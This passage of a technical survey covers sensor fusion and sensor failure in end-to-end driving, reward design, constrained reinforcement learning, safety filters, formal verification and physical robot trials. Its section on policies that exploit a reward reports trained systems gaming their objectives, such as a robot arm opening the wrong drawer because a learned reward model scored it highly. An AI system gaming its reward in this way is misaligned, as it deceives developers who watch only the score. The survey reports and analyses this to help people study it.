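|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80% | 78% | 25% |
| Policy B | 80% | 60% | 58% |

Retraining without the LiDAR measures how useful the sensor is. For policy A it adds only 2 points, because a camera-only network can learn to drive almost as well. But once trained with LiDAR, policy A loses 55 points without it, because it learned to take distances from the laser and never had to estimate them from images. Policy B gains far more from its LiDAR than policy A does, yet its score drops less when the LiDAR fails. The middle column is therefore more useful for deciding which sensors to buy, and the last column for judging the risk of a LiDAR failure on the road.

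Two training runs of the same network can easily differ by 2 points, so retraining without a sensor requires several runs. Switching a sensor off usually means feeding the network zeros, which it may never have received in training, so part of the performance drop can come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. If the network learned to make little use of the LiDAR because of modality competition during joint training, neither method will show how much a better-trained network could gain from it.

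A corrupted sensor can do more harm than a missing one because it still supplies data, some of it wrong. If a LiDAR is misaligned by one degree, the laser points from a pedestrian 30 metres away appear half a metre to one side, where the camera shows empty road.

The effect of sensor corruption on recorded data is a poor guide to its effect on the road. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested 72 kinds of camera and LiDAR corruption on recordings, then applied those that could run fast enough during live driving in a full-size Volkswagen at 20 km/h. Artificial raindrops disturbed the steering of a camera-based, imitation-trained network far more than a high-pass filter did on recordings, with average squared errors of 0.80 and 0.10. But the car finished its street route under the strongest raindrop corruption and had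 a collision under the strongest high-pass filter.

Lambertenghi and colleagues found the same mismatch in a separate modular system that used LiDAR. Thinning the point cloud removed about a quarter of the system's detections on average, yet the car finished the route. Impulse noise left 96% of the detections intact, but the car failed at every noise level. During the drives, vehicles briefly disappeared from the detections and reappeared, which could have disrupted the planner even though the average detection rate was high. Neither system combined the two sensors, so the study doesn't show whether fusion would have helped.

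### Sensor dropout

One way to reduce dependence on particular sensors is to make sensors fail during training. Liu, Siravuru and colleagues did this with *sensor dropout* in *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (2017). They trained their policies entirely by reinforcement learning, using two algorithms, in the racing simulator TORCS. The inputs were 10 numbers describing the car's motion and position, 19 laser distances and a small colour image.

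The method works as follows:

1. Each sensor's data becomes a separate block of features.
2. The algorithm picks one of the 2³ − 1 = 7 possible sets of working sensors at random. It never switches off all three.
3. It sets the features of the other sensors to zero.
4. It multiplies the remaining features by α, so that the later layers receive a total input of about the usual size.

The factor is

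α = Σ Kᵢ / Σ δᵢKᵢ

where Kᵢ is the number of features from sensor i, and δᵢ is 1 if the sensor is on and 0 if it is off. The image supplied 87.9% of the features, so hiding it multiplies the others by 1/0.121, or about 8.3. Each sensor belongs to four of the seven sets. With equal probabilities, the policy therefore practises without its camera 43% of the time.

Liu and colleagues also tried adding a penalty for choosing different actions with different sets of sensors. The penalty pulls all the actions towards the one that the critic rates highest.

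Adding random noise to the sensors lowered the score of the policy trained with sensor dropout by 9.8%, and a baseline's by 51.7%. The gap overstates the effect of dropout alone, because the baseline had a different design, with three single-sensor policies and a network that chose between them. The tests with blocked sensors give a more direct comparison. Without the image, a multimodal network trained with sensor dropout did far better than the same kind of network trained without dropout or with ordinary dropout, which hides individual features. The policy trained with sensor dropout could still drive with both the image and the laser blocked. However, sensor dropout slightly lowered the final score in training.

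However, the track had no obstacles or other cars, so speed and position were nearly enough to drive on, though they would not reveal a pedestrian. The blocked-sensor test also rescaled the remaining features, which requires identifying the failed sensor. That is easy if a cable comes loose, but much harder if low sun washes out part of an image.

### Weighting each region by its reliability

Mud on a lens damages only part of the image, so switching off the whole camera would waste usable data. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents VG-SAF, which estimates reliability region by region. VG-SAF uses a front camera and a LiDAR, and was trained to imitate CARLA's autopilot, without rewards.

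During training, a program adds eight kinds of camera fault, such as blackout, flare and mud, and five kinds of LiDAR fault, such as a blocked wedge of the scan. It also records where the damage is and how severe. From these records, the network learns to predict an unreliability value V for each region. Before fusion, it multiplies the region's features by

weight = t · exp(−ηV)

where t is the overall trust in that sensor and η is a learned positive number. The two sensors' trust values add up to 1, and neither can fall below 0.15. With t = 0.5 and η = 0.5, a region with V = 1 gets a weight of 0.30, while a badly damaged region with V = 8 gets 0.009.

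Tao and colleagues tested VG-SAF on Longest6, the predecessor of longest6 v2, with faults that lasted for a whole route. These are the average driving scores over three runs:

| Policy | Camera corrupted | LiDAR corrupted | Both corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 18.4 | – | – |
| LiDAR only | – | 16.8 | – |
| Both sensors, equal weights | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
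| VG-SAF | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

With a corrupted camera, adding a healthy LiDAR at equal weight gave a lower score than using the camera alone. The difference is within the variation between runs, but there is no sign that the LiDAR helped. TransFuser, which uses cross-attention to learn how to combine the two sensors, scored much higher, and VG-SAF scored higher still.

VG-SAF's lead of 8 to 14 points over TransFuser is encouraging, but the test faults were of the same thirteen kinds used in its training. The test routes were new, and some of the faults were more severe. The main comparison also has no run with both sensors working, so it does not show how much of its normal performance VG-SAF keeps when a sensor is faulty.

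In a second experiment, the team switched off the reliability weights in a network that had learned to use them. With about half of both inputs corrupted, this raised the error in the planned path from about 0.3 metres to 1.3 metres. The effect is larger than in the first experiment, but like the last column for policy A, it measures how much the trained network depends on the weights. It may overstate their benefit, because a network retrained without them might have found another way to cope.

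VG-SAF is weakest when a sensor fails completely. Total loss of the LiDAR signal lowered overall trust in the LiDAR by 0.47, but total loss of the camera signal lowered trust in the camera by only 0.11. Tao and colleagues suggest adding a separate sensor-health signal or a fallback policy for such cases.

### Adding an event camera

Another approach is to add a sensor with different weaknesses. Each pixel of an *event camera* sends a signal only when its brightness changes, within microseconds of the change. The camera produces little motion blur and works in both very bright and very dark scenes.

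Sakhai, Sithu and colleagues (2026), in *InterFuserDVS*, added event cameras to InterFuser, a driving network that combines three colour cameras with a LiDAR. The network learned to match an expert's path and to predict labels for traffic and signals, which is imitation with extra supervised tasks, although the paper's title includes "Safe RL-Based Decision Making". Hand-written rules can override the network's commands.

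InterFuserDVS had a driving score of 77.20 in CARLA, compared with 76.18 for InterFuser. It completed 100% of the route distance, up from 88%, but its infraction score fell from 0.84 to 0.77, which means heavier penalties for collisions and traffic violations. One of its rules lets the car drive through a red light after waiting 50 seconds, which may explain some of the extra distance.

The 1-point gain is very weak evidence for event cameras. Sakhai and colleagues tested their system on long routes in Town05 but list the result alongside scores from CARLA's public leaderboard, so the two systems may not have driven the same routes. They also did not report a score for their system without the event cameras or degrade any sensor in a controlled way. They describe the event camera helping the car brake in time when a pedestrian stepped out from behind a truck, but this is a single scene.

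*DeepIPCv3* (Natan, Dharmawan and colleagues, 2026) compared sensor sets, training each version three times. The network learned by imitation from recordings of a person driving a small wheeled robot among pedestrians, some of whom suddenly crossed its path. Half of the recordings came from the evening, when the light was poor, but none were artificially corrupted. The path planned with LiDAR and an event camera was closer to the human's than the path planned with LiDAR and a colour camera, by 8% at noon and 11% in the evening.

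Path error was 6% higher at noon and 10% higher in the evening with all three sensors than without the colour camera. Natan and colleagues attribute this to blurred colour images. The differences are small but in the same direction in both conditions.

The paper's claims about reaction time are less convincing. At noon, DeepIPCv3 reacted to crossings an average of 0.208 seconds after the human, compared with 0.226 seconds for the version with a colour camera, but both averages varied between runs by more than this 0.018-second difference. The recordings have four frames a second, so the delay in any one crossing must be a multiple of 0.25 seconds. An average of 0.208 could mean that the policy was one frame late in 83% of crossings and on time in the rest. The system also collected events over 250 milliseconds before processing them, which loses most of the sensor's speed. The team considered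 live tests too dangerous, so it is unknown whether the robot would have avoided the pedestrians.

### Cameras alone or several sensors?

Whether an extra modality helps can depend on how the network combines it with the others. *A Collaborative Multi-Modality Interaction for VLA-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions of a vision-language-action model on NAVSIM. A LiDAR-only version scored 91.0. Adding camera input through BEVFusion, an established fusion method, lowered the score to 90.3, while adding it through the paper's own method raised the score to 92.2.

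The camera adds surprisingly little, given that LiDAR cannot detect the colour of a traffic light. On NAVSIM's second version, which penalises running red lights, the gap between LiDAR alone and the full model was even smaller, at 0.6 points. Perhaps few of the benchmark's scenes depend on something only a camera can detect.

*WZPlanner* (Sahu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compares two nearly identical networks trained on recorded drives, one with a camera and one with a camera and LiDAR, in simulated roadworks where cones and barriers replace the usual lanes. Over 211 CARLA routes, the camera-only network had a driving score of 63.0 and the network with LiDAR scored 64.4. The network with LiDAR completed about six more routes successfully but had 47 collisions instead of 45. In fog, where a second sensor might be expected to help most, it scored slightly lower than the camera-only network,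 63.7 against 64.1.

However, the "camera-only" car also had a LiDAR, a separate laser scanner that controlled the speed of both cars and stopped them for obstacles. The experiment therefore shows that LiDAR helps little in choosing a path, but it did not test how well the car would brake with a camera alone. LiDAR helped somewhat more on real images, where it raised the score for locating the edges of the roadworks from 0.51 to 0.55.

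Camera-only systems have also matched or beaten TransFuser++, an established fusion system that uses LiDAR. On the roadworks routes, SimLingo scored 59 and TransFuser++ scored 26. *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes Crisp-Drive, a camera-only policy trained inside a world model with PPO and then group-relative optimisation. It scored 84.1 on Bench2Drive. The paper places it ahead of TransFuser++, but other teams list TransFuser++ at 84.2, so the two are better described as level.

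The best published results on long CARLA routes come from policies that fuse sensors. Nguyen and colleagues report that a version of TransFuser v6 with surround cameras and LiDAR scored 52 on longest6 v2, compared with 22 for SimLingo and 7 for HiP-AD, which use only cameras. Their best version used LiDAR, radar and a 140-degree front view, so adding another kind of sensor helped more than covering more directions with cameras. On Bench2Drive, *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports a score of 87.0 for an improved TransFuser++, about 2 points above SimLingo.

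None of these comparisons between whole systems isolates the effect of the sensors. SimLingo has almost four times as many parameters as the TransFuser++ ensemble it beat in the roadworks. Many of the older systems on Bench2Drive learned from a weaker expert than SimLingo and TransFuser++ did, and most of TransFuser v6's improvement came from changing its expert and its route input. The matched comparisons, which are better evidence, show a gain of only about 1 point from using a camera and LiDAR together. That gain would hardly justify the cost of a LiDAR, but average scores with working sensors are weak evidence of its value as a backup.

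### When a second sensor protects against failure

Two sensors protect a car only if they seldom fail together and the policy can drive with either one. Suppose there is heavy fog in 1% of driving hours. In fog, the camera and the LiDAR each have a 50% chance of failing in a given hour, and otherwise a 0.5% chance. Within each kind of weather, the failures are independent. Each sensor then fails in

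0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.005 ≈ 1%

of hours. An engineer who knew only this figure and assumed independence would expect both to fail in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of hours, or once in 10,000. The true figure is

0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.005² ≈ 0.25%

or once in 400 hours. The fog makes a double failure about 25 times as common as the engineer expects, although the correlation between the two sensors' failures is only about 0.25. A shared power supply or a splash of mud across both sensors would have a similar effect.

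How much protection remains depends on the policy:

| Policy | Hours in which it cannot drive |
|---|---|
| Camera only | 1.0% |
| Camera and LiDAR, needs both | 1.7% |
| Camera and LiDAR, copes with 80% of single failures | 0.55% |
| Camera and LiDAR, copes with every single failure | 0.25% |

If the policy needs both sensors, adding the LiDAR makes the car less reliable than using the camera alone, because the failure of either sensor is enough to make the policy fail. Sensor dropout and reliability weighting can lower the failure rate, but not below the 0.25% in the table. Going lower requires a sensor that fog affects less, or a way to stop the car safely when both sensors fail.

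Deliberate interference is harder to plan for because an attacker may be able to disturb both sensors at once, and failure rates from ordinary driving cannot be used to estimate how often that will happen.

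## What safety constraints and safety filters guarantee

In reinforcement learning, the reward determines how much risk is acceptable, whether or not its designers thought of it that way. A car with working sensors is still unsafe if its policy has learned to accept collisions.

### The crash rate that a reward accepts

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, examined the reward functions in 19 papers and developed eight checks for common flaws. One check is whether a reward function encourages driving habits instead of good outcomes, which was clearly the case in 13 of the 19 papers. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, also discourages moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

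Two other checks compare the total reward for reaching the destination, crashing halfway and staying parked. Knox and colleagues could make this comparison for nine papers, and in seven, crashing halfway earned more than staying parked. The reward in the paper that introduced CARLA gives 1 point per metre of progress and a few points for speed. It deducts 2 points for being entirely in the wrong lane and 0.00002 for total collision damage. A successful drive of 1 kilometre earns 1,003 points, a crash halfway 501 and staying parked 0. The car that crashes scores less almost entirely because it misses the reward for the rest of the route, so a crash one metre before the destination would lower the total by only about 3 points.

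In the other two papers, crashing earned less than staying parked. One can then calculate the share of successful drives, p, at which driving and staying parked have the same expected reward:

p = (G_parked − G_crash) / (G_success − G_crash)

Here G is the total reward for each outcome. In one paper, the policy has to cross a junction and receives about 0.8 points for success, −10.1 for a crash and −1 for not moving. This gives p = 9.1/10.9 = 0.83, so driving earns more reward on average than staying parked even if the car crashes in almost one of every six crossings, or once every 0.11 kilometres. With the other paper's reward, the corresponding figure is about one crash per kilometre.

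Even the strictest of the nine rewards allows about 2,000 times as many crashes as Knox and colleagues estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. One of the nine comes from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

With these figures, a policy can collect a high reward while crashing at a rate nobody would tolerate. The figures can't be used to predict how often the trained policies crash, though. Success still earns the most reward, so training favors avoiding a crash when the policy can.

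A common defence of small crash penalties is that large ones teach an unskilled policy to stay parked. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better policy or raising the penalty gradually. Post-training already starts with a competent policy, so this defence is weaker now than when those papers appeared.

### Policies that exploit a reward

Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because the teams had removed them by trial and error. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward until the policy drove satisfactorily. Recent studies have found subtler problems. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two versions of the planner ReCogDrive scored higher on NAVSIM after reward training but complied less with the direction of traffic, which the score did not include.

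Developers can sometimes close a loophole before training. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a score that checks a planned path only at 3 and 5 seconds, so the path could wander in between. The training reward therefore also checks it at 1, 2 and 4 seconds.

Loopholes are harder to spot when the reward itself comes from a neural network. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The policy had first learned by supervised training, and PPO then refined it with scores from Robometer, a model that compares camera images of an attempt with the written instruction. For comparison, they trained other copies with the simulator's exact measure of task completion. They also tested the policies on a physical arm, with 120 trials per row:

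| Reward | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, physical arm | Wrong drawer, physical arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| exact task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Robometer's scores raised the success rate, but the physical arm also opened the wrong drawer almost three times as often as before. A developer watching only the success rate would have thought training was going well.

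Luo and colleagues explain this with a formula for the best policy under a penalty for moving too far from the starting one:

new share of an outcome ∝ old share × exp(score / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose 17% of attempts succeed, 14% open the wrong drawer and 69% achieve little. If the first two outcomes score 0.7, the last scores 0.2 and β is 0.5, the new shares are 30%, 25% and 45%. Opening the wrong drawer becomes more common because it scores better than the attempts it replaces, even though it scores no better than success.

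The usual accuracy check did not reveal the problem either. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher about 85% of the time. When the failure was a wrong drawer, that rate fell to 54%, barely better than guessing. To fix this in simulation, Luo and colleagues redrew each attempt with the other drawers back in their original positions and scored those images instead. The share of wrong drawers then rose by only 1.9 percentage points.

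### Limiting the expected cost

*Constrained reinforcement learning* keeps safety out of the reward. Each collision or other unsafe event adds to a separate cost C, and the policy has to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected cost per episode and d is the limit. The usual method turns this into a single objective with a *Lagrange multiplier* λ, which acts as an adjustable price for cost:

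maximise J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

With a cost limit of 25 and a step size η of 0.01, a measured average cost of 45 raises λ by 0.2, which increases the penalty for unsafe driving. If the average later falls to 15, λ drops by 0.1. Designers no longer have to guess the right penalty, but they still have to choose the limit and define the cost.

The limit applies to the average across episodes, so it doesn't rule out a crash in any one of them. If each crash counts as 1 and the limit is 0.01 per drive, a policy may crash in one drive out of 100. A fleet that makes 10,000 drives a day could average 100 crashes a day without exceeding the limit. A limit of zero would rule out crashes in theory, but developers can only estimate the average from a finite number of drives. After 1,000 drives without a crash, the true crash rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at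 95% confidence.

An average does imply a weak limit on bad episodes. Since costs can't be negative,

P(C ≥ k) ≤ J_C / k

If the average cost per episode is at most 25, no more than a quarter of episodes can have a cost of 100 or more. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained policies with this limit using PPO-Lagrangian, which combines PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. In the hardest traffic of the MetaDrive simulator, 39.2% of test episodes had a cost above 25, and 31.6% had a cost above 100. Even if all the other episodes had zero cost, the average would have been above 31. The trained policies therefore exceeded even the limit on the average, in scenarios drawn from the training set.

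Those policies received simulator measurements instead of images. *SafeDojo* (2026) describes a test with camera input, in which a simulated arm must move objects without touching an obstacle. A vision-language-action model first imitated collision-free demonstrations. It then trained with group-relative optimisation and a Lagrange multiplier inside a learned video world model, where one network predicted success and another predicted the probability of contact at each step.

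SafeDojo averages the 16 highest contact probabilities in each episode and limits the expected value of that average to 0.2. The chosen policy scored 0.101, about half the limit, but averaging its published results over the 16 tasks with obstacles near the target gives a collision in about 27% of episodes.

The choice of cost helps explain how both figures can be true. An episode with three steps of certain contact and no other risk has a cost of 3/16 = 0.19, which is within the limit. The policy could therefore hit something briefly in every episode and still satisfy the constraint. Errors in the predicted probabilities could also leave further contacts uncounted.

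The training did reduce collisions, which occurred in about 36% of the imitation-trained model's episodes. SafeDojo also completed 53% of tasks without a collision, compared with 45% for SafeVLA, an earlier constrained method. But SafeVLA's overall collision rate was about 29%, so most of SafeDojo's lead came from completing more tasks rather than avoiding more collisions.

### Filters that replace an unsafe action

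A *safety filter* checks each action while the robot or car is running. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. It takes 0.5 seconds to react and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. It needs

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres

to stop. A simple filter lets the policy drive while the gap is larger than this and otherwise applies the brakes. It can guarantee that the car stops in time, whatever the policy does, if the measurements and the assumptions about braking are correct.

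One way to extend this idea is *reachability analysis*, which calculates in advance all the states from which the car can still avoid a collision. In the braking example, these are the combinations of gap g and speed v for which g ≥ 0.5v + v²/12. More complicated problems often have no such formula, so engineers calculate the safe states on a grid. With 100 values per variable, two variables need 10,000 grid points and six need a trillion.

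A *control barrier function* h is positive in safe states and falls to zero at the boundary of the safe region. The filter picks the action closest to the policy's choice that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh

For example, let h be the distance between a robot's hand and a mug, and let α be 10 per second. At a distance of 2 centimetres, the hand may approach at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and at 1 centimetre no more than 0.1. If the policy commands 0.5 metres per second straight at the mug, the filter slows the hand increasingly as it gets closer, but does not change sideways movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) calls this kind of correction "minimally invasive".

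*Responsibility-sensitive safety*, which the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, adds assumptions about how other road users behave. A car ahead that is also travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared needs at least 25 metres to stop, so in a simplified version of the rule the required gap falls from 43.3 to 18.3 metres. The guarantee no longer holds if the car ahead hits a lorry and stops much faster than assumed. It can also fail on a slippery road, where a following car that can brake at only 2 metres per second squared needs 110 metres to stop for a stationary obstacle.

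### A filter is only as good as its measurements

Suppose the filter in the first example receives a distance of 45 metres when the true gap is 40.5. Since 45 metres is above the braking threshold of 43.3, the filter lets the car continue at full speed. Even if the car braked immediately, it would hit the obstacle at about 21 km/h. If engineers know that the true distance is always at least 90% of the measured one, they can make the filter brake at a measured 48.1 metres. Such a margin does not help if the perception system misses the obstacle completely.

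Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, combined a barrier-function filter called AEGIS with camera-based robot policies. It works in four steps:

1. A vision-language model looks at the camera image and the instruction, and names the most dangerous obstacle.
2. An object detector finds that obstacle in the image.
3. Depth measurements from two viewpoints supply points on its surface, and the filter fits an ellipsoid around them.
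4. The filter makes the smallest change to the policy's action that satisfies the barrier condition for that ellipsoid and another around the robot's hand.

Hu and colleagues prove that the hand will never hit the obstacle if the ellipsoids fully enclose both. In simulation, however, only 69% of episodes were collision-free when the arm could move and rotate freely. They attribute the collisions mainly to misidentified or badly located obstacles and the removal of too many surface points. To remove stray measurements, the system discards the 20% of points farthest from the obstacle's centre, which can cut off protruding parts that the ellipsoid needs to cover. The proof also doesn't cover the rest of the arm, which sometimes hit things.

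The filter was still a large improvement for π0.5, a pretrained vision-language-action model that collided in most episodes. The results in *SafeDojo* are less favourable. When its developers added AEGIS to their own imitation-trained model, collisions became rarer, but so did completed tasks:

| Underlying policy | Collision-free, without and with AEGIS | Tasks completed, without and with AEGIS |
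|---|---|---|
| π0.5, all obstacle positions | 17% → 69% | 58% → 68% |
| SafeDojo's starting model, obstacles near the target | 64% → 82% | 52% → 32% |

A filter can help a policy finish its task by preventing collisions that would ruin it, such as knocking an obstacle in front of the target object. But it can also push the robot into positions that never came up in the policy's training. Hu and colleagues saw robots avoid an obstacle, end up unusually high above the table and fail to recover. The two tests show that a filter's effect on task completion depends heavily on the policy it filters. They don't show exactly when the harm outweighs the benefit, because they differ in policies and obstacle positions.

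### How much formal verification can prove

Instead of adding a filter, one can try to prove that the policy itself behaves safely. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) defines *formal verification* as proving that a network's output has a required property for every input in a specified set. For example, one might try to prove that the steering angle changes by less than 2 degrees if each pixel's brightness changes by at most 2 levels out of 255.

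Verification tools can do this by tracking ranges of values through the network. Suppose a hidden unit calculates max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), where x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The ranges tend to widen from layer to layer until they are too loose to prove anything. A tool can tighten them by analyzing the cases where each unit is active or inactive separately. With 300 such units there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, although good tools can rule out most of them.

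A standard test case for verification is a set of networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each network has 300 hidden units and takes only five numbers as input. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) describes controllers that act on such state estimates as relatively straightforward to verify, and treats systems that act on images as a separate problem.

In *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2022), Katz, Corso and colleagues studied a network that steered a taxiing aircraft from images of just 8 by 16 pixels. They trained a second network to generate these images from the aircraft's position, its heading and a few numbers for other variation. This let them verify the two networks together over a handful of inputs instead of 128 pixels, and prove that the aircraft would stay on the runway. But the proof covers only images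 that the second network can generate, so it doesn't apply when the image contains an unfamiliar shadow or a vehicle on the runway.

The policies in current driving and robot research are far larger. SafeDojo's camera images contain almost 200,000 numbers each, and CLEAR's driving model has about a billion parameters. Even a proof that covered every small change in brightness would not cover a pedestrian stepping into view, which can change thousands of pixels greatly. To prove that a car always brakes for pedestrians, engineers would first need a mathematical description of every image that contains a pedestrian.

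### Why use a filter if it brings back a modular interface?

The main argument for a filter is that engineers can verify a small component even when they can't verify the policy. The braking rule depends on a few explicit assumptions about distance, speed, reaction time and grip, which they can test separately. Engineers can also add a filter to an existing policy without retraining it, and the filter needs little computation. AEGIS's correction takes about 0.36 milliseconds per step, not counting the perception stage that finds the obstacle.

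Supporters of end-to-end learning can object that the braking filter restores the fixed interface they wanted to remove. It receives only a gap and a speed, so it would not slow the car for a parked van that might hide a pedestrian.

The guarantee is limited in the way this objection describes, but that isn't a good reason to leave out the filter. The policy can still use the whole image and slow down for the van, while the filter only blocks actions that are unsafe according to its own measurements. The more serious problems are unnecessary interventions, which may have kept AEGIS from completing some tasks, and errors that the filter shares with the policy.

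Suppose a policy misses an obstacle and chooses an unsafe action in one in 1,000 situations, and the filter misses one obstacle in 100. If these errors are independent, an unsafe action gets through once in 100,000 situations. But if both rely on the same camera and the filter misses half the obstacles the policy misses, an unsafe action gets through once in 2,000 situations, or 50 times as often. A separate sensor for the filter, like the laser scanner that stopped both cars in the simulated roadworks, could therefore do more for safety than a more elaborate proof.

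## Trials on physical robots

Trials on physical robots are few because each attempt runs in real time, somebody usually has to reset the scene, and a fall can break the machine. In simulation, a robot can fall a million times and the only expense is computing. But physical trials include what simulators leave out or get wrong, such as slipping feet, motor delays and glare on a lens.

### What ten successes in ten trials show

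Suppose a robot succeeds in ten trials out of ten. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)¹⁰. A robot that fails 10% of the time would still manage it in 35% of such tests. The usual 95% limit is the failure rate at which the chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten successes in ten trials still allow a failure rate of up to 26%. Twenty successes in twenty lower that limit to 14%, and getting it below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure. The limit applies only to conditions like those in the trials, which researchers often run in one or two places.

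### Randomised simulators and practice on the real machine

*Domain randomisation* is the standard way to prepare a policy for the sim-to-real gap. The simulator changes its own properties from one episode to the next, so that the real machine is, ideally, just one more variation. Training maximises the average return over all of them:

maximise E_ξ [ J(π, ξ) ]

Here ξ is a random draw of properties such as friction, mass and sensor noise, and J is the expected return of policy π under those properties. If training covers friction coefficients from 0.4 to 1.0 and the real floor has a coefficient of 0.6, the policy has been trained on similar floors, although nobody measured this one. A wet tile with a coefficient of 0.2 is outside the range. Widening the range can make the policy overcautious on floors with good grip, and no range prepares it for an effect that the simulator doesn't model.

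*Real-world fine-tuning* continues training on the physical robot. This exposes the robot to real friction and glare, but it requires time, supervision and a way to tell success from failure. Many teams combine it with randomised simulation. *ViTacLab* (2026) describes a touch encoder trained in simulation with randomised lighting and sensor noise, then fine-tuned during policy training on a real gripper. The gripper inserted a peg in 19 of 50 attempts, compared with 10 of 50 after training on real data alone. The gain is 18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 35.

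### Inserting a peg by sight and touch

A robot inserting a peg can find the hole with a camera, but it can detect small misalignments more easily from contact forces. In *Making Sense of Vision and Touch*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2019) gave a robot arm a colour and depth camera, a wrist force sensor, and measurements of its own position and speed.

A network first learned, without any reward, to compress all these inputs into 128 numbers. It had to predict, for example, how the image would change after the next movement, and whether a camera image and a force reading came from the same moment. The arm collected the 150,000 training samples in a little over two hours. Lee and colleagues then froze this network and trained a small policy on top of it, rewarding it for approaching the hole, lining up the peg and pushing it in. This second stage took about seven hours on the real arm and changed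 only 1.5% of the system's weights.

In 50 physical attempts per peg shape, Lee and colleagues' arm did about as well as in simulation, where it completed 78% of insertions. A policy trained on a triangular peg also inserted square and hexagonal ones more than 70% of the time. The physical trials don't show how much touch contributed, because the researchers removed sensors only in simulation. Performance there fell without colour, depth or force. It also fell, to 22%, when the network had all its sensors but was not trained to match images to force readings, so the extra sensor was of little use without that training.

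The holes in that experiment were about 2 millimetres wider than the pegs. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reach to Insert*, worked with gaps as small as 0.05 millimetres. Their arm learned by imitation to pick up the peg and bring it to the hole. Soft actor-critic then trained the insertion on the real arm, with a reward of 1 whenever a person judged that the peg was in. A person also took over when the arm got into trouble. After about 30 minutes of this, the arm could typically insert a peg without help. Each version made 75 attempts at each gap size:

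| Gap | Imitation only | Reward training without touch | Reward training with touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 mm | 57 | 73 | 73 |
| 0.25 mm | 18 | 59 | 71 |
| 0.05 mm | 0 | 39 | 50 |

Practice on the real arm made the largest difference, although the human corrections accounted for part of it. Touch clearly helped at 0.25 millimetres. At 0.05 millimetres, the 11 extra successes could be due to chance, but the peak force fell from over 50 newtons to 20.

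The trained policy acts on camera images alone. Force readings depend heavily on how the gripper holds the peg, and Meng and colleagues feared that this would destabilise the policy, so they gave the readings to the critic during training but not to the policy. Suppose two attempts look identical on camera, but the peg is jammed in one of them. A critic with touch can value the jammed attempt at 0.3 and the free one at 0.8, so it learns sooner which movements cause jams. The policy can learn to avoid those movements, but it cannot detect a jam by touch when one happens. Training also used touch to select which past attempts to replay, so the results don't isolate the critic's contribution.

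Both teams trained on real arms. In 2019, Lee and colleagues knew of no policy for contact-rich tasks that had learned from simulated touch, and they attributed this to inaccurate models of contact. *Tac2Real* (2026) has since described a simulator of soft touch sensors that is fast enough for RL, and reported a high success rate at inserting real pegs without further training.

### Walking when the terrain readings are wrong

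A legged robot can sense the ground ahead with cameras or LiDAR, and feel the ground through its joints and movements. Depth readings let it plan its steps, but tall grass registers as solid ground and the sensors often fail on snow. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to use depth readings when they are good and otherwise fall back on body sensing.

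PPO trained a teacher in simulation with exact knowledge of the terrain and friction. A student then learned to imitate the teacher from the readings that a real robot would have, starting from some of the teacher's weights. Randomisation covered the robot's mass, pushes against its body and slippery feet. The terrain readings had ordinary noise in 60% of the student's episodes and large offsets in 30%. In the remaining 10% they were practically useless. The student combines its inputs with a learned gate:

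belief = g(recent readings) + α × terrain features

Here g is a small network, and α is a set of weights between 0 and 1 that the student also computes from recent readings. If the feet keep sinking below the mapped surface, as in deep snow, the student can lower α and rely more on measurements from the robot's legs.

Miki and colleagues ran the student policy on the robot without fine-tuning. The robot completed a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike in 78 minutes without falling, about the time a hiking guide suggests for people. The team stopped it only to change batteries and refit a detached shoe. In a controlled test, the robot reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 centimetres, while an earlier controller that used only body sensing began to fail at 20 centimetres. With its sensors covered, the robot bumped into the first stair, adjusted its gait and continued climbing.

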